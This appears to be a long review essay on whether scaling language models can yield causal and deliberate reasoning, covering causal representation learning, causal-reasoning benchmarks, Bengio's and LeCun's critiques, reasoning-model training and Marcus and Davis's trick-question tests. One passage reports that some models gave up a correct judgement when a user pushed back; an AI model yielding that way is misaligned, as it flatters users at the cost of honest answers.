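Bareinboim and colleagues write in a footnote that if a system can represent only questions at one level, no amount of computation or data will let it draw conclusions at a higher one. This does not by itself refute the scaling hypothesis, because they warn in another footnote against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result for causal inference. Scientists often draw causal conclusions from observations by adding assumptions, such as a diagram of which variables can affect which. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), which also finds that the first two levels never merge without assumptions, notes that researchers sometimes justify theirs from expert knowledge. Whether the theorem limits language models therefore depends on whether training can supply the assumptions.

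### More data or more varied data

In February 2021, less than a year after GPT-3, *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, by Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, proposed a detailed alternative to larger models, in which machine learning would look for causal mechanisms. One co-author, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, was also arguing that neural networks lacked slow, deliberate "System 2" reasoning.

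Their central assumption is that the world consists of independent mechanisms, so that changing one leaves the others alone. Their example is a set of weather stations, each with an altitude A and an average temperature T. Altitude affects temperature, and one can write the joint distribution in two ways:

P(A, T) = P(A) × P(T | A) = P(T) × P(A | T)

Both factorisations are mathematically correct. But Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, while the physics that makes high places cold is nearly the same in both. A learner that moves from one country to the other has to relearn only P(A) if it uses the first form, but both factors if it uses the second. Schölkopf and colleagues generalise this into the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in circumstances usually affect only a few of the true mechanisms.

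This gives a way to tell which coin is the cause without an experiment. Suppose a second record comes from a place where X lands heads 70% of the time, and X causes Y as before. Y still matches X 90% of the time, whatever X shows, but the chance that X is heads when Y is heads has risen from 90% to about 95%. Only one factor has changed if X is the cause, while two have changed if Y is. A learner that favors sparse changes will therefore conclude that X causes Y. The second record helps because it comes from different conditions; more tosses under the original conditions would not have shown which coin was the cause.

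Schölkopf and colleagues argued that larger datasets of the same kind do not make a system robust, because ordinary learning theory guarantees good predictions only when new cases come from the same distribution as the training data. When the distribution changes, the worst-case error can be arbitrarily large. They considered the objection that a huge model could be trained on enough situations to cover every intervention. They replied that nobody can check in advance whether the data are varied enough, and that a learner with correct causal assumptions should do better than one without them.

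They conceded, however, that bigger models with bigger datasets often do better on unfamiliar data, at least in the short term, and they cited GPT-3 among the advances made without explicit causal methods. They also treated pre-training on a huge and diverse corpus as one way to approximate the robustness they wanted. Their claim about data of the same kind is sound, but it is unclear whether it applies to the web text that language models learn from, which comes from many countries, periods and professions. The advantage they expect from built-in causal assumptions depends on those assumptions being right, which is also hard to check in advance.

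### What causal representation learning delivered

The altitude example starts with two named variables, but a camera supplies only pixels. A learner has to discover that the scene contains a lamp, a ball and a table that can change separately. Causal representation learning is the attempt to find such variables, and the mechanisms that connect them, in raw data.

Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that a learner cannot identify the true underlying factors from observations alone. If two independent factors each follow a standard bell curve, rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new factors that are also independent and bell-shaped, each a mixture of the originals. Either pair could have generated the same images, so a method that recovers one pair mixes the factors of the other. *A Commentary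 on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data. It also notes that the theorem concerns arbitrary datasets and does not account for structure that real ones may have, so some methods might still find the right factors in practice.

Later theorems, called identifiability results, specify what extra information is enough to ensure that only one answer fits the data, up to harmless changes such as relabelling. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (2022) shows that when d hidden variables affect one another linearly, d interventions are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Other results rely on data recorded over time, or on several views of the same scene.

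Practice has lagged far behind theory. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) built a test that they thought any general method should pass. A coloured light shines through two rotating polarising filters onto a camera. Five settings control the image: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary network trained on images labelled with these settings could recover all five, so the images contained the necessary information.

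Gamella and colleagues tried one method from each of three main families, and none consistently recovered the settings. The first received 60,000 images, including a batch for an intervention on each setting. On a scale where 1 is perfect recovery, it scored 0.89 on images from a noise-free simulator but 0.29 on the real ones. The second failed to separate the two filter angles, although one of its inputs was a sensor reading that tracked one angle almost perfectly. Most of the methods struggled even with the simulated data.

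*Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports that every standard measure of identifiability fails in at least one common setting. When the true factors are correlated, the measure behind the 0.89 and 0.29 scores can reach 0.97 for a representation that has not isolated them. Because this error inflates scores, it casts more doubt on the field's successes than on the failure in the light experiment. Realistic tests are scarce because researchers rarely know the true causes behind real images. *CausalVerse* (2025) tries to ease this problem with detailed simulations.

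The programme has therefore clarified which data and assumptions a learner needs, but it has not produced a general-purpose rival to large language models. Although the theorems still hold, this result is disappointing for anyone who expected the programme to replace scaling.

### Text as a record of experiments

The theorem applies to language models only if their training data are purely observational, but text often describes what happened when people intervened. Suppose people write about the two coins. If X causes Y, some of them will report that Y turned over when they turned X over. If Y causes X, they will report that turning X over did nothing to Y. The two cases produce different text, so a model can lower its loss by learning which coin influences the other. Medical journals, repair manuals and complaints about failed recipes are full of reports of interventions.

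The theorem still holds for the text itself, since reading alone does not show how people would have written if someone had interfered with them. But this does not prevent a model from learning the causal facts that the writers reported. Michael similarly pointed out that Java code contains tests that specify what programs do when they run.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, accepted that language models can acquire causal facts from text. They describe a "meta" causal model whose variables are themselves causal facts about other systems. They conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it has picked up correlations between such facts in its training text and is reciting them like a parrot. They judged the models of the day weak even at reciting. This is a better objection than a direct appeal to the theorem. But most people also learn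 from others that aspirin relieves headaches, so learning a causal fact from testimony cannot by itself count against a learner. Failure on new problems whose answers nobody has written down would count against it.

Lampinen and colleagues argued in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that a passive learner can learn a general strategy for experimenting from records of others' experiments, then use it once it can act. To find out whether X causes Y, for example, it would know to set X and watch Y. Explanations in the training data helped. The paper cautions that active learning can be much more effective, and that its demonstrations rest on simplifying assumptions.

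Developers have since given models more chances to act. Bareinboim and colleagues themselves place reinforcement learning at the level of intervention, and the reasoning models and agents of 2026 have been trained with a great deal of it. The theorem does not prevent such systems from learning from the results of their own actions.

### Tests of causal reasoning in language models

Early assessments distinguished knowing causal facts from discovering new ones. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues were hopeful, describing language models in their title as "opening a new frontier for causality". Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, judged that models could answer from existing knowledge like a panel of experts, but could not yet discover new causal knowledge or support high-stakes decisions.

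*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin et al., 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a dataset of more than 200,000 items about variables with no real-world meaning, so that stored facts could not help. Each item lists which variables correlate, and which stop correlating once others are held fixed, and then proposes a causal relation. The relation counts as valid only if it holds in every causal diagram that fits the list. For two variables that merely correlate, "A causes B" is invalid. With three or more, the correlations are sometimes enough to establish a causal relation. For example, if A and B are unrelated in general but become related once C is held fixed, then under the dataset's assumptions C must be an effect of both.

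GPT-4 did little better than random guessing, with an F1 score of 29 out of 100 against 20. F1 combines the share of "valid" verdicts that were right with the share of valid relations found. Fine-tuning seemed to solve the problem, since one small model reached 95. But the models had learned the wording of the questions. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) recount in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* that the small model's score fell to 55 when the testers paraphrased the questions. A fine-tuned GPT-3 dropped from 86 to 47 when the testers renamed the variables.

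Later models did much better without fine-tuning. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024), Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues led five models through the steps of the PC algorithm, a standard procedure for this kind of problem. All five improved, and the gains held up under paraphrasing and renaming. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar then tested reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 66 when a single prompt described the steps and 84 when each step had its own prompt. Part of the rise since GPT-4 comes from the prompts, which told the models what procedure to follow. The results show that reasoning models can carry out a causal inference from unfamiliar premises rather than only recite, but not that they would have chosen the method themselves.

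A high score on a causal reasoning test can still be misleading. CLadder, another dataset by Jin and colleagues, contains yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels and supplies the causal diagram and probabilities needed to answer them. Recent models often score above 90%. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found that many of the questions can be answered just by comparing the first two probabilities. A random forest, a simple statistical method, reached 87% using only surface features of the questions. When the team deleted the diagram and background, five leading models lost at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted the probabilities, which made the answers impossible to calculate, the models still beat chance by 11 to 21 points. On one question, changing "hard-working" to "working" took GPT-5.2 from always right to almost always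 wrong.

On CounterBench, a similar dataset from other researchers, the leading models scored about 50%, no better than guessing. This result is hard to interpret because the random forest scored 79% on the same questions. Surface features evidently predict many of CounterBench's answers too, but the leading models were apparently not using them. Clarke and colleagues concluded that the models had probably learned CLadder's patterns from copies in their training data. Their evidence shows that success on CLadder does very little to prove causal reasoning, but it does not show that the models cannot reason about causes.

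*CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) sorted errors across 5,147 cases from ten domains and found other failures that an overall score would miss. Some models treated an association as if it were the result of an intervention, and some gave up a correct judgement when a user pushed back.

The most demanding recent test, *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), is closer to a statistician's job. It generated stories about invented causal systems, each with a table of data, and gave twelve models the tools to analyse them. Some questions could not be answered from the story and the data, and the correct response was to say so. On questions with a right-or-wrong answer, GPT-6 Astra scored 96% on an exam modelled on real datasets and 90% on a harder one. GPT-5.5, from the previous generation, scored 81% and 69%, and the weakest model, Gemma 4 26B, scored 59% and 47%. The stories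 describe the causal links in words, so the models did not have to discover them from correlations alone, and the theorem never implied that they would fail. Every model could identify the causal diagram from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that the data were enough to answer a causal question when they were not. Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined only about half of the unanswerable ones.

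## Arguments that text prediction is not deliberate reasoning

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known doubters of scaling, had helped to invent deep learning and shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. Both argued that the networks of the day could make quick, intuitive judgements but could not think a problem through, and that making them bigger would not change this.

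### Bengio's System 1 and System 2

Psychologists use "System 1" for fast, automatic judgement and "System 2" for slow, deliberate reasoning. Bengio (2019) applied the terms to AI in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, a lecture at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, about six months before GPT-3 appeared. One slide included the question "Just get a bigger brain?", and Bengio thought that would not be enough. He said existing systems needed far more examples than people do, relied on labels that people supplied, and made stupid errors. He described current deep learning as System 1 and future deep learning as System 2.

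*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) illustrates the difference with a commuter driving home. On a familiar road the driver can chat with a passenger, but when roadworks block the way, the driver has to concentrate and may ask the passenger to be quiet. People switch to deliberate thought when conditions change, and they can follow a new traffic rule as soon as somebody states it, though clumsily.

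Bengio doubted scale because some new situations are absent from the training data, not just rare in it. His example was a person trapped in a car who breaks the window with a headrest. Someone who has never seen or heard of this can still think of it by combining familiar ideas. If a combination has zero probability in the process that produced the training data, even infinite data from that process will not include it. This argument is sound, but like the causal researchers' argument about data of the same kind, it is hard to apply because web text is so varied. For example, breaking a car window with a headrest is common motoring advice.

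### The assumptions Goyal and Bengio wanted to build in

Any finite set of examples fits many different rules, so a learner needs some preference among them, called an inductive bias. Image networks, for instance, have long been built on the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears in the picture. Goyal and Bengio proposed further assumptions based on how people seem to think consciously.

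One claim was that the things people can name each depend directly on only a few others. To predict that a dropped ball will fall, a person needs to know very little else about the room. Having so few dependencies can greatly reduce how many numbers are needed to describe the probabilities. A table with the probability of every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts needs 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, numbers. If the facts can be ordered so that each depends directly on at most two earlier ones, 80 numbers are enough.

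They also wanted modular networks, with separate parts for separate mechanisms. Bouncing balls move independently until they collide, so a network could model each ball separately and combine information only at collisions. This applied the causal researchers' assumption of independent mechanisms to the network, so that a change in one mechanism would affect only one module. In the 2019 lecture, Bengio presented an early version called Recurrent Independent Mechanisms, in which several small networks exchange information sparsely. He reported that it performed better when conditions changed.

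Their third proposal was a bottleneck. According to global workspace theory, from neuroscience, the brain has many specialised parts working at once, but only a few items at a time enter a shared workspace, which broadcasts them to all the parts. Goyal and Bengio put its capacity at roughly the content of one sentence. Transformers already use attention, which takes a weighted average of items, so three items might contribute 70%, 20% and 10%. Goyal and Bengio wanted the network to select only one item or a few. They expected the bottleneck to force the network's modules to share a common code, which would let the network recombine the modules to solve new problems.

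In a revised text that cites work from 2022, they called more data and computing power "important but insufficient" without such additions. Yet they described built-in assumptions as "training data in disguise", and accepted that a learner could make up for weak assumptions with more data, though it might need exponentially more. They also accepted that the advantage of even good assumptions may shrink on very large datasets. These concessions change the question from whether scaling alone can work to how much data and computing power it would need, which is much harder to settle in advance. They also said that nobody yet knew how to combine all the assumptions efficiently in one system.

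### LeCun's plan for a machine that plans

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published a position paper called "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" in June 2022. In the abstract, reposted by Benzon in *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he asks how machines could learn as efficiently as animals and learn to reason and plan. He explains the proposed design in detail in a set of lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024).

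At its centre is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the system takes a given action. A perception module first turns the input from the sensors into a representation of the current state, s₀. The world model f then predicts each following state from the previous state and an imagined action: s₁ = f(s₀, a₀), s₂ = f(s₁, a₁), and so on. Before acting, the system searches for the sequence of actions that minimises

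C(s_T) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_T)

Here C measures how far the final state is from the goal, and G penalises unsafe states along the way. Engineers already use this method, called model predictive control, with hand-written world models. LeCun wanted the system to learn its world model and to plan at several levels. For a trip from a New York office to Paris, the top level would plan to go to the airport. Reaching the airport would then be the goal for a lower level, which would plan how to get a taxi.

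LeCun wanted the world model to predict abstract representations of the future rather than raw video. Much of what a camera sees is unpredictable, such as the exact movement of every leaf beside a road, and a model that must predict every pixel has to account for all of it. His joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, converts both the present and the future into abstract representations and predicts the second from the first, so it can omit details like the leaves while still representing the cars. However, a network that gave every scene the same representation would predict perfectly and learn nothing, so JEPA training includes extra terms that keep the representations informative.

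The case against training on text alone was partly about quantity. LeCun calculated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has received about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerves, some 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. He repeated the argument with different numbers in November 2026, according to *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* (杨, 2026). His estimate for the eyes had fallen from 20 megabytes a second to 2, and training sets had grown, so the child and the model had each received around 100 terabytes. LeCun still concluded that text alone would never produce human-level AI, so his conclusion does not depend much on the ratio. The better argument is that people learn a lot about objects and movement that nobody writes down.

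### The compounding-error argument

LeCun later added an argument that fits on one line. Suppose that each new token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. Better training can reduce this error rate, but Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that cutting it to 0.1% only raises the length at which half the answers fail from about 70 tokens to about 700. In his 2024 slides, LeCun calls language models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

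The algebra is correct, but Miranda points out that it assumes a constant error rate, independent errors and no recovery. LeCun acknowledged the independence assumption. Slides from a New York University seminar, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, include the words "assuming independence of errors". In *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recalls that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

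The assumption that an answer can't recover from an error matters even more. Miranda suggests comparing the formula with a model in which it can recover. If each token has a 1% chance of taking an answer off track and a 10% chance of bringing it back, the share of answers on track settles at 0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 91%, and stays there however long the answers get.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) instead drops the assumption of a constant error rate. It argues that most of the risk comes from a few key tokens, such as those that choose the method in a proof, and that the rest are rarely wrong. The table assumes a 1% error rate for ten key tokens and 0.01% for the rest.

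| Assumption about errors | Correct after 100 tokens | Correct after 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% per token, no recovery | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% per token, 10% chance of recovery per token | 91% | 91% |
| Ten key tokens at 1%, the rest at 0.01%, no recovery | 90% | 82% |

A defender of the formula could define an error as a token after which no continuation can be correct, which makes recovery impossible by definition. But a slip that the model later corrects would then not count as an error, so e would be the rate of unrecoverable errors only. That rate may be tiny, and the argument includes no estimate of it.

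Experiments are needed to show how often real models recover from errors. One point made in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a forum discussion, is that a model writing out its reasoning can reach a wrong answer, revise it and finish with the right one. But *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes models that reliably correct an error when told that it came from someone else, but miss the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced these misses by 89.3%, which suggests that the models were often able to find the error but did not do so. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (2025) treats accumulating errors as a real problem and lets the model go back and replace recent tokens. LeCun identified a real weakness, but the formula greatly overstates it.

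### How reasoning models are trained

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024, get direct practice at recovering from mistakes. Developers train an ordinary large language model further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths questions with known answers, programming tasks with tests, and theorems that a proof checker can verify.

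In a typical version, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, each with a long chain of thought before the answer. A program gives each attempt a score r, usually 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters θ in proportion to

Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ ln p(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the problem, yᵢ is everything the model wrote in attempt i, and r̄ is the average score. The last part of the formula, ∇ ln p(yᵢ | x), is the direction to change the parameters to make that attempt more likely. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the two right attempts get a weight of +0.75 and the six wrong ones −0.25. The model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the right attempts. Over many problems, patterns of writing that lead to right answers become more common.

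When only the final answer is scored, nobody has to mark the individual steps. An attempt that reaches the right answer after correcting a mistake earns the same score as one that was right throughout, so models can learn to check their work and backtrack. Ordinary text prediction gives less practice at this, because writers usually delete their false starts before publishing. Models trained on final-answer scores still have trouble with errors early in a long answer. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats these errors as the main structural weakness of token-by-token generation and proposes correcting an answer one segment at a time.

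The long chain of thought also gives the model more computation for each answer. LeCun had objected that a language model performs a fixed number of steps between input and output, however hard the question. The number is fixed for each token, but not for a whole answer. A model with 100 billion parameters does roughly 200 billion operations per token, so a 20-token reply takes about 4 trillion. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about 500 times higher, and the later tokens can build on the earlier ones. Developers can use even more computation by running many attempts and choosing among them by a vote or with a checker.

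### Whether reasoning models refute the critics

A reasoning model is still a language model in the sense LeCun criticised. It writes one token at a time and has no separate world model or cost module. In 2024 LeCun said such models were not good for reasoning, planning, maths or using tools. He also recommended abandoning generative models and using reinforcement learning only when plans made with a world model went wrong. Developers got much better reasoning by combining generative models with reinforcement learning. The claim that only a major redesign could fix the problem was therefore wrong, at least for mathematics and programming.

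Bengio's objection held up better. He had said that deep learning lacked a slow, sequential, verbal kind of thinking, and developers did have to add a stage of training to make models good at it. A chain of thought also resembles the bottleneck that he and Goyal wanted, because at each step the model has to select a single token out of tens of thousands, and all its later computation can use that token. But the bottleneck came from feeding the model's own output back to it as input. It did not need a network of specialised modules, and the underlying transformer stayed much the same.

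Supporters of scaling can reply that reinforcement learning depends on the text prediction stage before it. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds occasionally, at least on easier problems, and large-scale text prediction supplies one. Even before reasoning models existed, large models could write out useful steps when prompted.

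Reasoning models are therefore evidence against the claim that more text prediction would be enough by itself, and the critics deserve credit for doubting it. These models also fit Sutton's bitter lesson, because the added stage is a general method that can use more computing power.

### The critics and their alternatives in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models. The company has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In an April lecture, he called the industry's bet that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026).

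But his examples have changed. Jo (2026), in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*, reports that in October he agreed that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but said it lacks a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect, and that robots still struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do without training. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he explained that predicting the next word works well in maths and programming because they involve predictable sequences. This explains original proofs poorly, because nobody has written them before. His point about robots is stronger, and he was already making it in 2024.

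Bengio's public concerns have moved to safety. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes LeCun as the only one of the three Turing Award winners who is not deeply worried about the risks of AI, which implies that Bengio is. Bengio's worry is not a retraction of the System 2 critique, because a person can fear what current systems might do and still think their design is incomplete.

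The alternative architectures have done best at perception. DINOv2, an image network from the same family as JEPA, reached 86.5% on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, when researchers froze it and trained only a simple classifier on top. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained text networks on pairs of descriptions of the same scene. They measured how closely each network's representations matched DINOv2's by taking a set of matched images and texts, finding each item's ten nearest neighbours in both networks, and counting the overlap. Their JEPA, with 109 million parameters, scored 0.184, against 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion. On the same body of text, next-token prediction needed 42 times as many samples as training on such pairs to reach the same score.

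This is good evidence that LeCun's kind of training can learn some things about the visual world much more efficiently. But 0.184 means fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten, and the test does not involve reasoning. The paper's theory also does not cover JEPAs that predict the results of actions, which are the kind LeCun's planner would need.

Robots test that planner more directly. *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다* (김, 2026) reports that in October the AMI Labs researcher Quentin Garrido proposed joining a world model, which predicts the results of actions, to a faster model that chooses movements. Garrido cited research in which robots completed 70% of their tasks. LeCun's standard, from his 2024 slides, is a ten-year-old who learns to clear the dinner table in one go.

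## Hand-picked failures: testing GPT-2 and GPT-3 with trick questions

Other critics tested the models directly with questions that any adult could answer. They published the absurd replies and inferred that the models did not understand what they were writing about. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, did this repeatedly, often with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who specialises in commonsense reasoning.

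### Marcus's tests of GPT-2

Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the philosopher John Locke's view that people acquire almost all their knowledge from experience. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of web text, with no built-in grammar or concept of an object. If it came to understand language, that would support Locke's view.

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, Marcus (January 2020) praised the model's fluent prose and ability to stay on topic, then gave it sentences to complete. When one trophy was added to two on a table, GPT-2 gave the total as five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave a total of 24. It named a suitable language for someone who grew up in Athens, Rome, Rio de Janeiro or Shanghai, but did so for only one of five less prominent places, Figueres in Spain. It completed a sentence about a person from Hamburg by saying they spoke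 fluent English. Its answers also varied between attempts, and for a man from Delphi it gave Greek, Latin or "Coptic Arabic".

Marcus did not say how many prompts he had tried, though he reported a score of about 20.6% on his own pilot benchmark. He concluded that Locke's hypothesis had failed "so far" and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. The errors were real, but they came from one model of one size, and the dispute was about what larger models would do. The forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* reports that GPT-3 later handled the same examples well when a user presented them as questions to Stephen Hawking.

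### Cranberry juice and grape juice

OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts in August 2020. He ran about 80 distinct prompts, most of them at two settings, for a total of 157 tests. One setting always produced GPT-3's most probable continuation, and the other added some randomness. Marcus and Davis counted 71 continuations as successes (reasonable), 70 as failures (clearly unreasonable) and 16 as flawed (nearly right or barely possible).

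Marcus and Davis (2020) call these totals "essentially meaningless" in the full list, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They wrote the prompts to be difficult and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game answered sensibly and kept no record of how many they dropped. The totals therefore cover only questions that another version of GPT-3 had already got wrong.

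Their magazine article, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), printed six of the failures. In the first, GPT-3 was given a short story to continue, in which you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add about a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay. You try to smell it but can't, because you have a bad cold. You are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

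Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 had learned which words tend to follow a story like this one, and had not inferred anything about mixing two fruit juices. Other tests in their full list support them better than this example alone. They ran the same story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant in place of the grape juice. With randomness turned off, the drinker ended up in hospital with each substitute and died only after the grape juice. The structure of the story evidently affected the ending more than the substance did. But the story would also lead a human reader to expect poison, since writers rarely mention that someone can't smell a drink unless something is wrong with it.

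GPT-3 got the question right when Marcus and Davis rewrote it to explain that some mixtures were dangerous and others fine, and to offer two answers to choose from. GPT-3 chose "This is a safe mixture." Marcus and Davis said this was little comfort, because nobody could know in advance which wording would work.

### Nonsense questions

In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described another set of failures in *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious*, an article in *The Economist*. He and a colleague, David Bender, had asked GPT-3 questions with no sensible answer. It answered that fried eggs eat toast and fruit for breakfast, and that Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time in October 2017. Hofstadter called the answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He thought most users missed this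 because they asked only questions that published text already answered. He also thought a future system combining language with vision, hearing and physical action might learn to recognise absurd questions.

In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, the forum user rictic (2022) replied with a different prompt, which told GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense and to answer normally if it was about something that had really happened. GPT-3 then often rejected the nonsense. The phrase came from earlier experiments, including *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, in which GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and recognised 29 of 36 sensible ones. Some of its mistakes suggest that it relied on superficial resemblance. For example, the prompt gave a question about where rocks learn to play the piano as an example of nonsense, and GPT-3 then also rejected the question of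 where people learn to play it.

Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He added a third option, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that GPT-3 could not answer. GPT-3 chose among the three options better than chance, but it still rejected some meaningful questions and answered "I don't know" when asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet.

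One reader of rictic's post pointed out that the new prompt made the task much easier. Nonsense questions are rare in ordinary text. Suppose a model initially gives each question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense. To reach 80% confidence that a question is nonsense, it needs evidence about 40,000 times more likely to appear in a nonsense question than in a sensible one. If the prompt includes a warning about nonsense questions, the initial chance might be 1 in 3, and the evidence would need to be only eight times more likely. A crude clue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" in the same sentence, could be enough.

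The changed prompt therefore refutes Hofstadter's claim that GPT-3 had no idea when it was writing nonsense, but it does not show that GPT-3 would notice without a warning. Readers of the post reported that ChatGPT, released that November, handled Hofstadter's examples without a warning. In a June 2023 interview, quoted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, Hofstadter said he would never have expected deep thinking from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, and that this "just shows that I'm naive".

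### What one success or one failure can show

*Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* points out that these tests can prove that GPT-3 knows how to do something but not that it doesn't, because a slightly different prompt may get a much better result. One success shows that a prompt can elicit the ability, provided the model was not guessing or repeating an answer from its training data. A failure may be due to a missing ability, the wording of the prompt or random variation.

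Marcus counted it as an error when GPT-2 continued a sentence about growing up in Trenton, New Jersey, with "I speak fluent Spanish". But this may be a good prediction of what a person would write, because an American writing in English has little reason to mention being fluent in English. A later version of GPT-3 also continued the sentence with Spanish, but it answered English when the blogger Scott Alexander asked for the likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton.

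For someone who needs a right answer every time, a single failure on an easy question is more informative than a single success. In their article, Marcus and Davis made a claim about reliability, that "you can never really trust" what GPT-3 says, and a claim about ability, that it had "no sense whatsoever" of how words relate to the world. Their examples are good evidence for the first claim but weak evidence for the second. The examples also could not show how often ordinary users would meet such errors.

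### Alexander's list of repaired failures

In June 2022, *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022) described a cycle in which Marcus would show that a model failed at some trivial task, a bigger model would succeed at it a year or two later, and critics would find a slightly harder task. Alexander gave old failures to the latest version of GPT-3. It got five to seven of nine GPT-2 failures right, depending on how strictly one marked them, and scored 4.5 out of six on the failures from the 2020 article. In its new continuation of the grape juice prompt, the drinker took a sip to see whether the juice had ruined the taste.

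One possible explanation was that OpenAI had corrected the published examples by hand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*, a blog post from that March, had raised this suspicion after a question that used to get wild explanations began to get the same sensible answer every time. Alexander checked by also asking a similar question in each case, and found no sign of hand correction.

Marcus (2022), in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to get any given example right. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because the newer models still made the same kinds of errors about objects, people and causes. Davis had just found a new error on his first try. Asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, GPT-3 answered nine months, on the grounds that a new cow takes that long to be born.

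Davis and Marcus also reran their whole list, which was a better test than Alexander's because he had retested only failures. Even an unchanged model that got each prompt right half the time would seem to fix about half of its old failures on a second try. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) reports 40 successes on 80 prompts, or 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. Some answers had become worse, which Alexander's test could not have shown. In 2020 GPT-3 had correctly counted seven frogs on a log after two of six left and three joined, but in 2022 it counted five.

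But the gain of five percentage points is also imprecise. It could easily be chance with so few prompts, and the marking was strict. One answer sensibly suggested asking the waiter for a soup spoon, but Davis and Marcus failed it because it went on to suggest a fork. They marked as flawed the new answer about grape juice, that the drink would not taste great but would "probably be fine". They acknowledged that bizarre answers had become much rarer and errors subtler, which their three grades could not fully capture. Davis described a further batch that month, in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and left out about ten right answers to one story.

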